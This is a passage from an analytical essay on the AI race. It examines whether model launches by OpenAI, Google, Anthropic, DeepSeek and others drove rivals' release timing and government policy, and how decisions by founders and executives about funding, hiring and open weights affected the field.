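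Gemini 3 was only part of the cause. Gemini's monthly users had grown from 450 million in July to 650 million in October, before the new model's release. Altman might well have raised the alarm that winter without the launch, though perhaps not in the same week.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo. Fidji Simo, then its head of applications, told reporters that the company had been building the model "for many months" and that the code red had helped but was not the reason for launching that week. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, points out that outside testers had been using GPT-5.2 for several weeks, which suggests OpenAI had finished it before the code red. But according to Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*, The Verge's sources said OpenAI had planned to launch later in December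 and moved the date forward because of competition.

Simo had an obvious reason to play down any panic, and The Verge relied on unnamed sources, but the accounts conflict only about the date. Even if OpenAI had meant to wait until 31 December, customers got GPT-5.2 just 20 days early. In exchange, OpenAI delayed advertising, Pulse and the agents. The code red lasted eight weeks, according to a Fortune headline. It directed staff towards the consumer chatbot in the same winter that businesses were showing how much they would pay for agents such as Claude Code, so responding to Google may have slowed OpenAI's response to Anthropic.

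A company can also release sooner by lowering its standards. Google's response to ChatGPT is an example, since Google had previously held back its own chatbot because of its faults. Goldman recalls that the first Gemini models produced inaccurate images and text and that Google's AI search summaries told people to eat glue and rocks. Google's haste embarrassed it, and the risk of such embarrassment limits how far a well-known firm can lower its standards. It is less clear that OpenAI lowered its standards for GPT-5.2. There is no public evidence that it skipped tests, and Simo said that OpenAI only releases models when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols.

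*Racing to Release* (Liu, Kang and Yang, 2026) tried to measure the reward for being early on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It covered 805 popular base models from 2024 and the 66,935 versions that other people built on them over the next year. After allowing for downloads, each extra 30 days between the base model's release and a version's release was associated with roughly 3 per cent fewer "likes" for that version. Doubling the number of competing versions released in the same week was associated with about 4.5 per cent fewer.

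These penalties are small, and the one for lateness may partly be an artefact, because Liu and colleagues counted all the likes on one day in February 2026, when later versions had had less time to collect them. The researchers also acknowledge that likes measure popularity, not quality. The study suggests that being early helps slightly in a crowded field, but nobody in it had billions of dollars at stake, and it did not test whether developers hurried when they expected a competitor to release.

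### How often the lead changes

Epoch AI has tracked how long each model stays at the top of its index, counting a new lead whenever a release's estimated score beats that of every earlier model. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Another 17 models had taken the lead by June 2026, and they kept it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these later leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

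The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* took this to mean that the lead had "changed hands 17 times". The lead changed that often between models, but much less often between companies. A later list by Epoch AI also gives 17 changes by June 2026, but OpenAI overtook itself in eight of them, and the lead passed from one company to another in the other nine. After GPT-4's long lead, the median time a company stayed in front was about 11 weeks. The ninth change between companies is doubtful, because Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro only narrowly on the later list and trails it narrowly in Epoch's earlier figures. Epoch counts any increase in score as a change at the top, even one well within the margin of error.

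Google led twice, and OpenAI took the lead back within two to four weeks each time. OpenAI's releases may not have been responses to Google, because it already had both models. It had announced o3 in December 2024, about three months before Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it had apparently finished GPT-5.2 before it declared a code red. Leads also get shorter when companies release more often, even if they ignore each other.

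### Launches that coincide by chance

Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the benchmarking company Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, "the bet will be that OpenAI is soon to follow and vice versa". That prediction would often be right even if the two companies ignored each other. If a developer has four rivals, and each releases a model at random times, once every 60 days on average, together they average one release every 15 days. The chance that at least one rival releases a model within t days after a launch is 1 − e^(−t/15).

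| Time after a launch | Chance that at least one of the four rivals releases |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 6% |
| 7 days | 37% |
| 14 days | 61% |
| 30 days | 86% |

Even if companies never reacted to each other, more than a third of launches would have a rival's launch within a week. Actual releases are bunched even more closely because companies avoid weekends and holidays and choose the same conference seasons.

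Epoch AI's release dates allow a rough check on Angelopoulos's bet. According to its list, Anthropic launched models on 12 days between late February 2025 and the end of June 2026. In four of those cases, OpenAI launched something on the same day or within the next week. But OpenAI released so often that chance alone would produce two or three such cases, and would produce four or more about one time in five. Anthropic followed within a week of two of OpenAI's 14 launch days, and chance would again produce two or three. With so few launches, a modest tendency to react could easily go unnoticed, but these dates give no good reason to believe there is one.

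Both of Anthropic's quick follow-ups came on the same day as OpenAI's launch. On 5 February 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. Two shared launch days in 16 months are harder to attribute to chance, which would produce them roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the time. One company may have heard of the other's plans and changed its date, but it could not have changed much else, because training and testing a model takes longer than a day.

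Models take too long to train for many supposed reactions to a rival's launch to be real. If a model appears three weeks after the launch and outside testers have had it for most of that time, the launch could have affected its release date, price or publicity, but hardly the model itself. After five or six months, a company could have post-trained a model in response, as Anthropic seems to have done with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Whether it did depends on what its researchers were already working on before the launch.

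Internal documents are better evidence of a company's response than the intervals between launches. Altman's memo of 1 December establishes that he moved staff and postponed projects, although it can't show what he would have done a month later without Gemini 3. Comparing a release plan from before the rival's launch with the revised plan would show how many days the company moved its release forward. Companies keep such plans private, and the only public trace of one for GPT-5.2 is The Verge's anonymously sourced report of a launch "later in December".

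## How governments respond to a launch

Governments publish far more of their plans than AI companies do. Draft laws, budgets and strategy papers carry dates, so anyone can check whether a policy that followed a launch existed in some form before it.

In the usual account, a launch first gives the public a demonstration it can understand without technical knowledge. Journalists and politicians take it as proof that the country is falling behind or faces a new danger. Officials who already have a plan offer it as the answer, and the government turns it into spending, export controls or rules for companies. In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon found a similar pattern in American policymaking, in which advocates keep solutions ready and attach them to whichever problem has people's attention. If he is right, a launch can affect which existing plan succeeds and when, but it rarely produces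 a new one.

A long, detailed policy published a few weeks after a launch was probably being drafted before the launch. A provision that appears only in a draft written after the launch is better evidence that the launch influenced the policy, though other events between drafts might also explain it.

### AlphaGo and China's plan of 2017

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In May 2017, it beat China's Ke Jie, then the best player in the world. Two months later, China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

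In Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race*, the researcher Jeffrey Ding calls the first match a "watershed moment" because broadcasters showed it all over China. The authorities forbade Chinese websites to cover the second match live, even in text, according to the scholar Gabriele de Seta.

Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, reports that two professors who advised on China's AI plan called AlphaGo's victory a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) and Quartz give much the same account, but all three rely on one New York Times article, which did not name the professors. In Quartz's summary, the professors said only that the Go defeats played a role. Ding also lists the Chinese policies that came before the plan, which can be used to check the professors' claim.

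| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | China starts "Internet Plus", an industrial policy that officials later tie to AI |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| April 2016 | Ministries publish a robotics plan that also covers AI |
| July 2016 | The government announces 15 science "megaprojects", none of them on AI |
| February 2017 | The government adds AI as the sixteenth |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
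| June 2017 | The city of Tianjin announces a $5 billion AI fund |
| 8 July 2017 | The State Council completes its AI plan |
| 20 July 2017 | The State Council publishes it |

The State Council's *A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) was completed only six weeks after Ke Jie's last game against AlphaGo, according to the date in a translation. Officials could hardly have taken just six weeks to write a national plan with output targets and tasks ranging from voice recognition to deep-sea robots. China had also made AI a megaproject, a status that brings substantial funding, three months before Ke Jie played.

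Lee Sedol's defeat is a better candidate. Four months after it, AI was still missing from the list of megaprojects, but it had been added seven months after that. AlphaGo may well have helped change officials' minds in between. But the Obama administration also published an AI strategy in October 2016, and Ding finds evidence that Chinese officials use American strategy as a reference point. AlphaGo probably made AI a national priority sooner, but local governments and ministries were already moving in that direction.

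Private investors moved before the government did. Ding notes that China gained more AI companies and investment in 2014–2016 than in all earlier years combined, and Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, make the same point about China's technology giants. In an extract published by the Asia Society, the investor Kai-Fu Lee describes Chinese venture capital as responding to the plan and says it made up 48 per cent of the world's AI venture funding in 2017, but the plan did not come out until late July of that year.

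South Korea responded even faster. On 17 March 2016, two days after Lee's last game, President Park Geun-hye announced about $860 million for AI by 2020 and called the country lucky to have had the "AlphaGo shock", according to Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*. Her officials must have had much of the programme ready. The money didn't bring South Korea to the frontier either. Analysts in the South China Morning Post's *Now it’s personal* still thought it was far behind China and the United States.

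China's plan then alarmed Americans. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to the plan's publication, and describes how technology companies soon used those fears to argue against regulation. AlphaGo may therefore have affected American policy indirectly, by influencing China's plan, though the rivalry between the two countries depended little on it.

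### ChatGPT and the rules of 2023

Governments produced a lot of AI policy in the year after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, but the four main regulators had all started work on it before the release.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Export controls on AI chips, October 2022 | Voluntary commitments by companies, July 2023; executive order, October 2023 |
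| United Kingdom | Proposal for light regulation, July 2022 | £100 million AI taskforce, April 2023; Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 |
| European Union | Proposed AI Act, April 2021 | New duties for general-purpose models, added during 2023; political agreement, December 2023 |
| China | Rules on AI-generated media, 25 November 2022 | Draft rules on generative AI, April 2023; final rules in force, August 2023 |

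The policy that mattered most to the race predates ChatGPT. On 7 October 2022, 54 days before the launch, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The department tightened the limits in October 2023. ChatGPT had made AI more prominent by then, but a simpler reason for the change was that Nvidia had designed chips for the Chinese market that fell just under the original limits.

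In the EU, the launch changed a law that was already being negotiated. The European Commission's proposal sorted AI by use, with strict duties for systems that select job applicants, for example. A chatbot has many uses, so it fitted this scheme badly. Member states had begun to discuss general-purpose systems in 2022, but after ChatGPT's launch the European Parliament added duties for the companies that make the underlying models. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models, partly because they wanted European developers to be able to compete.

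China's internet regulator drafted rules for generative AI less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, partly because it could build on the rules for AI-generated media it had issued five days before the launch. The final version was milder than the draft and exempted systems that companies don't offer to the public.

The American order and the British summit are harder to imagine without chatbots. President Biden's order combined measures on innovation and American leadership with protections for privacy and workers, according to AGORA's summary of the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. It also made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Britain's taskforce became an institute for testing such models. Other events also encouraged governments to act, including GPT-4's release and researchers' public warnings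 in the spring of 2023, but the warnings reached a much larger audience because so many people had tried ChatGPT.

Some governments were cautious from the start. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 and allowed it back four weeks later.

Even if ChatGPT caused all the new measures of 2023, Altman's decision to launch it in November 2022 did not bring them forward by much. Politicians would probably have reacted at least as strongly to the GPT-4 chatbot that OpenAI planned to release by March, so the measures would have come perhaps three months later.

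### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Engelsberg Ideas' *China’s AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems* reports that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on three benchmarks and cost 27 times less per token (a word or part of one). It also cites evidence that R1 did worse in private tests of practical tasks.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3, the model underlying R1 |
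| 13 January 2025 | The Biden administration announces limits on chip exports to most countries |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 21 January | OpenAI and partners announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres |
| 23 January | President Trump gives officials 180 days to write an AI action plan |
| 24 January | Meta says it will invest $60–65 billion in 2025 |
| 27 January | Nvidia loses about $590 billion in market value |
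| April | The US restricts sales to China of Nvidia's H20 chip |
| July | The US lets H20 sales resume and publishes the action plan |

Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent on 27 January, then the largest one-day loss of market value by any company in American history. Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips if DeepSeek could train a good model so cheaply. But DeepSeek had published its cost estimate, about $5.6 million for V3's final training run, a month earlier without causing a panic. By the time the shares fell, R1 had appeared and DeepSeek's app had climbed to the top of Apple's American download chart, and as with AlphaGo, the public demonstration had more effect than the technical report.

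Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry that day, but he had already ordered the action plan. OpenAI had also already announced Stargate, a day after R1's release, which was too soon for its partners to have put it together in response. The restriction on the H20 is the most plausible effect of R1. Members of Congress from both parties cited DeepSeek when they asked for it, although officials had been considering the idea under Biden. The restriction lasted about three months.

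People also used R1 to support opposite conclusions about the existing export controls. Critics said the controls had failed, since a Chinese company had nearly caught up. Supporters, including Amodei, replied that they were now more important than ever. Both sides could cite the chips DeepSeek used to train V3, which Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2022 limits and the US banned a year later.

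Spending on AI rose despite investors' fears. In February, Alphabet planned to invest $75 billion in 2025, then raised the figure to $85 billion in July and at least $91 billion in October. Meta raised its plan to at least $70 billion, and Nvidia's shares reached a record in June. Cheaper AI can increase demand for chips if people use it much more, and fear of DeepSeek may have made American companies more willing to spend. But Meta had announced a large increase before the crash, and Stargate was already in preparation before R1 came out. R1 therefore probably neither sped up nor slowed the growth in spending.

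Italy blocked DeepSeek's app within ten days of R1's release, and Australia banned it from government devices in early February. Both cited risks to data or security.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to about 40 selected organisations so they could repair their software first. The Economist's *Could AI’s leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* later described "panic among policymakers".

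| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 7 April | Vice-President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent question technology companies about AI security |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos; Bessent and the head of the Federal Reserve meet bank chiefs |
| 10 April | The Bank of Canada meets the country's major banks |
| 6 May | The White House says it is considering an order on vetting new models |
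| 21 May | Trump calls off the signing |
| 2 June | Trump signs a revised order |
| 12 June | The US bars foreigners from using two newer Anthropic models |
| 30 June | The US lifts the ban |

Officials were worried about Mythos before the public knew about it. Vance and Bessent questioned tech companies about AI security before Anthropic released the model, according to torre.news' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also discussed Mythos's hacking ability with the government before the release. So Bessent's meeting with the bank CEOs was a response to the model and to Anthropic's warnings, and might have happened without a launch.

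Regulators elsewhere had to respond to a product that most of them couldn't test. South Korea's financial authorities held an emergency meeting with banks' and insurers' security chiefs, according to Bug's *Uzbuna među europskim i svjetskim regulatorima zbog Anthropica*. ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve had no access to Mythos for at least three months after warning the banks. Britain's AI Security Institute did test it and found a clear advance over earlier models, especially in attacks with many steps, according to Philenews' *AI Mythos*. The same article cites experts who thought publicity might be inflating the threat.

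The alarm changed the direction of American policy. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Less than a month after Mythos, his economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that companies should release risky models only after they had proved them safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

A few last-minute phone calls nearly stopped the order. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Trump cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had called that morning to warn that voluntary reviews could become a licensing system and give China the lead. Bessent's faction still wanted the order, and Trump signed a version of it 12 days later.

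Under the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers can choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Government testers had already signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and PPC Land (2026) notes that the order closely resembles the mandatory requirement Trump had abolished. Mythos increased support for this existing idea in the White House, and Trump's doubts about slowing companies down probably helped shorten the access period.

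A government order that delays launches can have little effect on how quickly AI capabilities advance. If every model waits an extra 30 days, launches remain just as frequent. Developers can also keep using the model internally during the delay.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company had to switch both models off for every customer. Foreign staff at Anthropic also lost access, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), so the ban could have slowed research as well as sales. The government lifted it after 18 days. It had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reports. If GPT-5.6 would have caused similar alarm without Mythos, then Mythos brought official caution forward by only two or three months. But officials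 may have been quicker to restrict GPT-5.6 because Mythos had already alarmed them.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* compared a fall in American technology shares to the DeepSeek shock. Within a week, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Singh's *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* reports that Bessent threatened sanctions and that the Commerce Department began investigating whether Chinese companies were getting restricted chips.

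These complaints predated K3. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that officials had spent months examining whether companies were sending chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad, and that a May memo had restated the ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese firms. Anthropic had said in February that it had traced more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, according to The Insider's *Китайские власти пообещали ответные меры на угрозы США наказать разработчиков Kimi K3*.

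Moonshot denies copying and credits changes to its model's design. The timing gives its denial some support in the case of Fable 5, which was new in June and offline for 18 days of that month. Moonshot therefore had little time to use Fable 5 for more than the last stages of K3's training. The timing doesn't rule out earlier copying from other Claude models.

K3 fits the pattern of a public demonstration followed by policies that officials already wanted, but this time officials talked about theft as well as falling behind. They also meant their threats to slow a rival down. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures. According to LiFO, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Google signed a letter against restricting open models, but Anthropic did not. ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) argues that a ban would handicap American researchers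 while everyone else kept using the models.

### Cause or occasion

The Trump administration's change of position after Mythos, the duties that the EU added after ChatGPT, and perhaps China's late addition of AI to its megaprojects support the view that launches redirect policy. Other cases suggest that launches mostly give governments an occasion to act on ideas they already had. These include the chip controls, the work behind China's 2017 plan, and how quickly officials used K3 to argue for measures they were already considering.

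The two views can be reconciled, because a policy can have supporters for years and still need an event to get it adopted. Bessent's faction probably could not have persuaded Trump to sign a testing order in 2025. How much a launch speeds up a policy depends on how long its supporters would otherwise have waited for another suitable event. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention a recent period in which companies released six models in three months. When launches come that often, determined supporters are unlikely to wait many years for an opportunity, so a single launch will usually bring their policy forward by months.

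How governments respond to a launch seems to depend partly on whose product it is. China and South Korea responded to a foreign program with funding, and the US responded to DeepSeek and Moonshot with talk of competition and limits on China. When American companies released ChatGPT and Mythos, the US responded mainly with safety measures. Britain and the EU also responded to those two launches mainly with rules and testing, perhaps because neither had a developer close enough to the lead for them to think they were losing a race.

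## Founders' and executives' choices: new companies, money and staff

An executive can affect the AI race without launching a product, by starting a rival company, committing billions of dollars, hiring a competitor's researchers or publishing a model's weights. How much such a decision speeds up the field depends on what it adds. When a researcher leaves Google to join a new company, the field gains if the company raises money that would not have gone into AI otherwise, if Google replaces the researcher with someone new to the field, or if the researcher can now release work that Google would have held back. The field can also lose if both companies use scarce chips to train nearly the same model.

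### The founding of OpenAI

Google bought DeepMind, then a small London company, in January 2014. Hassabis and his co-founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale and later spent years negotiating with Google for more legal independence. Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, disliked the idea of Google owning it.

On 25 May 2015, Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, so it might be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He thought he could recruit many of the top 50 researchers for a "Manhattan Project for AI". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection that draws on documents from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman was arguing that if somebody will build the technology anyway, one more builder does little harm. He didn't mention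 that a new competitor might make Google hurry.

OpenAI (2015) announced its founding on 11 December 2015 and said its funders had committed $1 billion. Musk had proposed that figure because the $100 million Altman and Greg Brockman had in mind would look hopeless next to Google's and Facebook's spending. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, according to a March post by OpenAI (2024). CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* puts Musk's share at $38 million. In February 2016, Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years, according to an email in the Tech Emails collection.

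Researchers were harder to get than donations. On the morning of the announcement, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI. He asked to raise the founding team's pay, and the next day their salaries rose from $175,000 to $275,000. In return, OpenAI asked them to promise to ignore all other offers. Musk offered to call anyone who was wavering. Two months later he wrote that OpenAI would either hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind".

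Brockman's emails also show what the recruits could have earned elsewhere. DeepMind had offered John Schulman $250,000 a year, and Facebook had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba about $1.25 million. Google was paying Ian Goodfellow $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares. OpenAI warned in its draft announcement that its pay would be low. But according to a press report, reposted by dagblog, on OpenAI's tax forms, it paid Goodfellow more than $800,000 in 2016, even though he only joined in March. He returned to Google the following year.

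Most of OpenAI's founding researchers would therefore have worked on AI anyway, at Google, DeepMind or Facebook. OpenAI added about $135 million in donations and some engineers from outside the field, such as Brockman, who came from the payments company Stripe. It also created an organisation willing to release a chatbot when Google was not. That willingness took seven years to matter, but it probably affected the pace of competition more than the money or the engineers did.

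### From scarce researchers to scarce capital

In February 2016, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people and that large computing clusters "play a less important role". By June 2017, he attributed 95 per cent of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. OpenAI had 600 graphics chips, and he estimated that Google's main AI laboratory had about 100,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost about $12 million to buy and half as much again to run for a year.

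Donors could have covered that bill, but Sutskever expected it to grow exponentially. On 13 July, Brockman reported that Musk doubted whether a nonprofit was still the right form. Eight days later, Musk forwarded a newspaper article about China's new AI plan and called it "maybe another reason to change course".

The founders agreed on a for-profit company but not on who would control it. In a December 2024 post, OpenAI, which was then defending itself against Musk's suit, said Musk had wanted to be chief executive and to own more than half the equity (OpenAI, 2024). In the emails it published, Musk proposed that he appoint four directors and the other founders hold three seats. He expected the board to grow to about 16, which would reduce his share of the votes to a quarter. But adding a director would require the consent of all but one of the existing directors, so Musk's four appointees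 could have blocked any expansion and kept their majority.

Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted. In September they wrote to Musk that they were afraid of giving him "unilateral absolute control", and he replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Reid Hoffman, another donor, covered salaries. Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, but the staff didn't want to work there, and he left in February 2018. Musk disputes this account. His lawyers quoted Brockman's private journal in court, and OpenAI accused Musk in another post of picking out misleading passages. The jury rejected his case in May 2026, but it found only that he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle the dispute over what happened.

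OpenAI was able to replace Musk's money. In December 2018 he told OpenAI that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it" and put its chance of staying relevant at zero. He was right about how much money it needed. In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investment, and Microsoft invested its first $1 billion that July. By May 2026 OpenAI had raised $122 billion from outside investors, according to SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*.

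### The departure that produced Anthropic

Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research when he left in late 2020 with several colleagues, including Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper. Many who stayed saw the departure as a rebuke to Altman's approach, according to The Indian Express. The group could take its experience but not OpenAI's code, models or chips.

Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on the dangers of AI. It raised another $580 million in April 2022, most of it from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Some of these investors backed Anthropic because of its emphasis on safety and would probably not have given the same money to OpenAI. OpenAI still trained GPT-4 without the people who had left, though it might have done so sooner with them. The split began by moving people from one company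 to another, and within two years it had added a second team that could train models near the frontier.

Hassabis and his colleagues had stayed and tried to negotiate independence for DeepMind. Google ended the talks in the spring of 2021, a few months after Amodei's group left OpenAI, and DeepMind remained an ordinary subsidiary. Founders who leave can set the new company's rules, but they must first replace the funding that the old company's owner provided.

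Employers in California can do little to stop such departures, because state law voids almost all agreements not to work for a competitor. They can sue over stolen secrets, but the theft is hard to prove. In June 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI over an engineer because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced him to steal anything, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

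New companies are just as vulnerable to staff departures. Fortune (2026) reported that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised about $2 billion for Thinking Machines. In January 2026, at least five people left the company within days, most of them for OpenAI. Fortune took this as a sign of how hard it has become for a new American laboratory to compete with the established ones.

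### Zuckerberg's hiring campaign

Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025. In June, Zuckerberg agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and made its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, head of a new Meta laboratory. He also personally approached researchers at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which Meta's executives called an exaggeration. Zuckerberg published a first list of hires at the end of June and still wanted about 50 more, according to TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of an interview with the journalist Kylie Robison.

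Pay in the industry had already risen a long way. Victor, in *OpenAI’s New Weapon in Talent War With Google*, had reported packages of $10 million for researchers. OpenAI's valuation had also risen from under $20 billion to $260 billion in four years, so a rival had to offer a great deal to tempt researchers who held its shares, and even then it might fail. "Why would you go to a less advanced lab just for money?" one person asked Woo, in *Inside the Great AI Talent Auction*. Robison doubted that researchers who believed they were building a transformative technology would want to build it for Zuckerberg.

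The career of Andrew Tulloch, an engineer, illustrates both sides. In early 2016 he was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook and was close to joining OpenAI, but the pay cut worried him, and he stayed for seven more years. He later worked at OpenAI and helped found Thinking Machines. In the summer of 2025 he turned down Zuckerberg, who had reportedly offered him up to $1.5 billion over several years. Meta said the reported offer was inaccurate. He returned to Meta that October.

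Other recruits left quickly, and at least two returned to OpenAI within about two months. In October, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division. Scale also lost some of its best customers because of its deal with Meta. Google and OpenAI didn't want a supplier half owned by a competitor, so they moved their work elsewhere.

Meta's capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, but Zuckerberg had announced most of that increase in January, months before the hiring campaign. In the year after Llama 4, the gap between Meta's best model and the leader on Epoch AI's index shrank from about ten months of progress at the recent rate to about five. Llama 4 was an unusually weak starting point, so Meta would probably have narrowed the gap somewhat without the new staff.

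### Publishing weights

Zuckerberg had earlier bet on giving models away. In July 2023, Meta released the weights of Llama 2, free for most commercial uses. Releasing weights is perhaps the cheapest way for one executive to help the whole field, since the company has already paid for training, but nobody can recall the copies afterward. DeepSeek later built some of the smaller versions of R1 on Llama models.

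Publishing can also help with hiring, because researchers want others to see their work. In January 2016, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI would eventually share less of its science, but that sharing everything was right for now "for recruitment purposes".

Zuckerberg's decision to release Llama 2 openly was easier to replace than OpenAI's founding, because other developers were also releasing open models. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had released its Falcon model for commercial use weeks before Llama 2, and Alibaba and the French company Mistral published models within the next few months. Llama 2 was better than Falcon and attracted far more developers, so Meta probably made good open models available some months earlier. Most of the benefit went to companies behind the frontier. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published.

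### Musk and Colossus

Musk started xAI in March 2023. In 2024 it turned a disused factory in Memphis into a data centre called Colossus and, by its own account, had 100,000 Nvidia chips running there in 122 days. It doubled that number in another 92 days. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said such a project normally took years. The local grid couldn't supply enough electricity at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines, and residents objected that it was running many of them without permits.

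Musk could move quickly partly because he controlled several companies. CNBC reported in June 2024 that he had told Nvidia to send 12,000 chips meant for Tesla to his social network, X, which worked closely with xAI. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to switch them on. If so, redirecting the chips put them to use sooner. But Nvidia could not meet demand in 2024, so most of the chips in Colossus, xAI's Memphis data center, would otherwise have gone to other buyers. Colossus therefore initially shifted computing power to xAI more than it increased the total supply.

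It did put xAI among the leading AI developers. Grok 3, which xAI trained there, briefly topped Arena's public ranking in February 2025, less than two years after the company began. But by February 2026, half of the company's twelve founders had left. xAI had also become part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, as The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* notes.

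| Company | Money committed | Position reached |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $700 million raised by April 2022 | An unreleased chatbot, months before ChatGPT |
| xAI | About $12 billion raised in 2024 | Briefly first in Arena's ranking, February 2025 |
| Thinking Machines | About $2 billion raised in 2025 | Level with an 11-month-old OpenAI model, July 2026 |
| Meta | $72 billion of capital spending in 2025, plus $14.3 billion for Scale | From about ten months behind the leader to about five |

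These sums are not directly comparable, since Meta's includes the computers that run its social networks. Even so, Anthropic got close to the frontier for about a hundredth of what Meta spent in one year. It started when training was much cheaper, and its founders had just built the best language model in the world. A company with enough money can get chips within months if the supplier has them, but acquiring that kind of experience with money is slow and unreliable.

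### Votes and boards

Zuckerberg could make these bets because nobody at Meta can dismiss him. His shares carry ten votes each, while publicly traded shares carry one. If a founder owns a fraction f of a company in shares with k votes each, and all other shares have one vote, the founder holds kf / (kf + 1 − f) of the votes. A founder with ten votes a share and 13 per cent of the company therefore has 60 per cent of the votes, and keeps a majority as long as the holding stays above one-eleventh of the company, or about 9 per cent.

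Other executives have less freedom:

- Alphabet has similar shares, but its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half the votes. Sundar Pichai runs the company with their consent, and Hassabis reports to him.
- Musk holds most of the votes at SpaceX but not at Tesla. In January 2024 he said he would rather build AI products elsewhere unless he had about 25 per cent of Tesla's votes, the same share he had called his minimum for OpenAI's board in 2017.
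- A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business, which became a public benefit corporation in 2025, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). Altman has no special voting shares.
- Anthropic created a trust, whose members own no shares in the company, to choose a majority of its directors.

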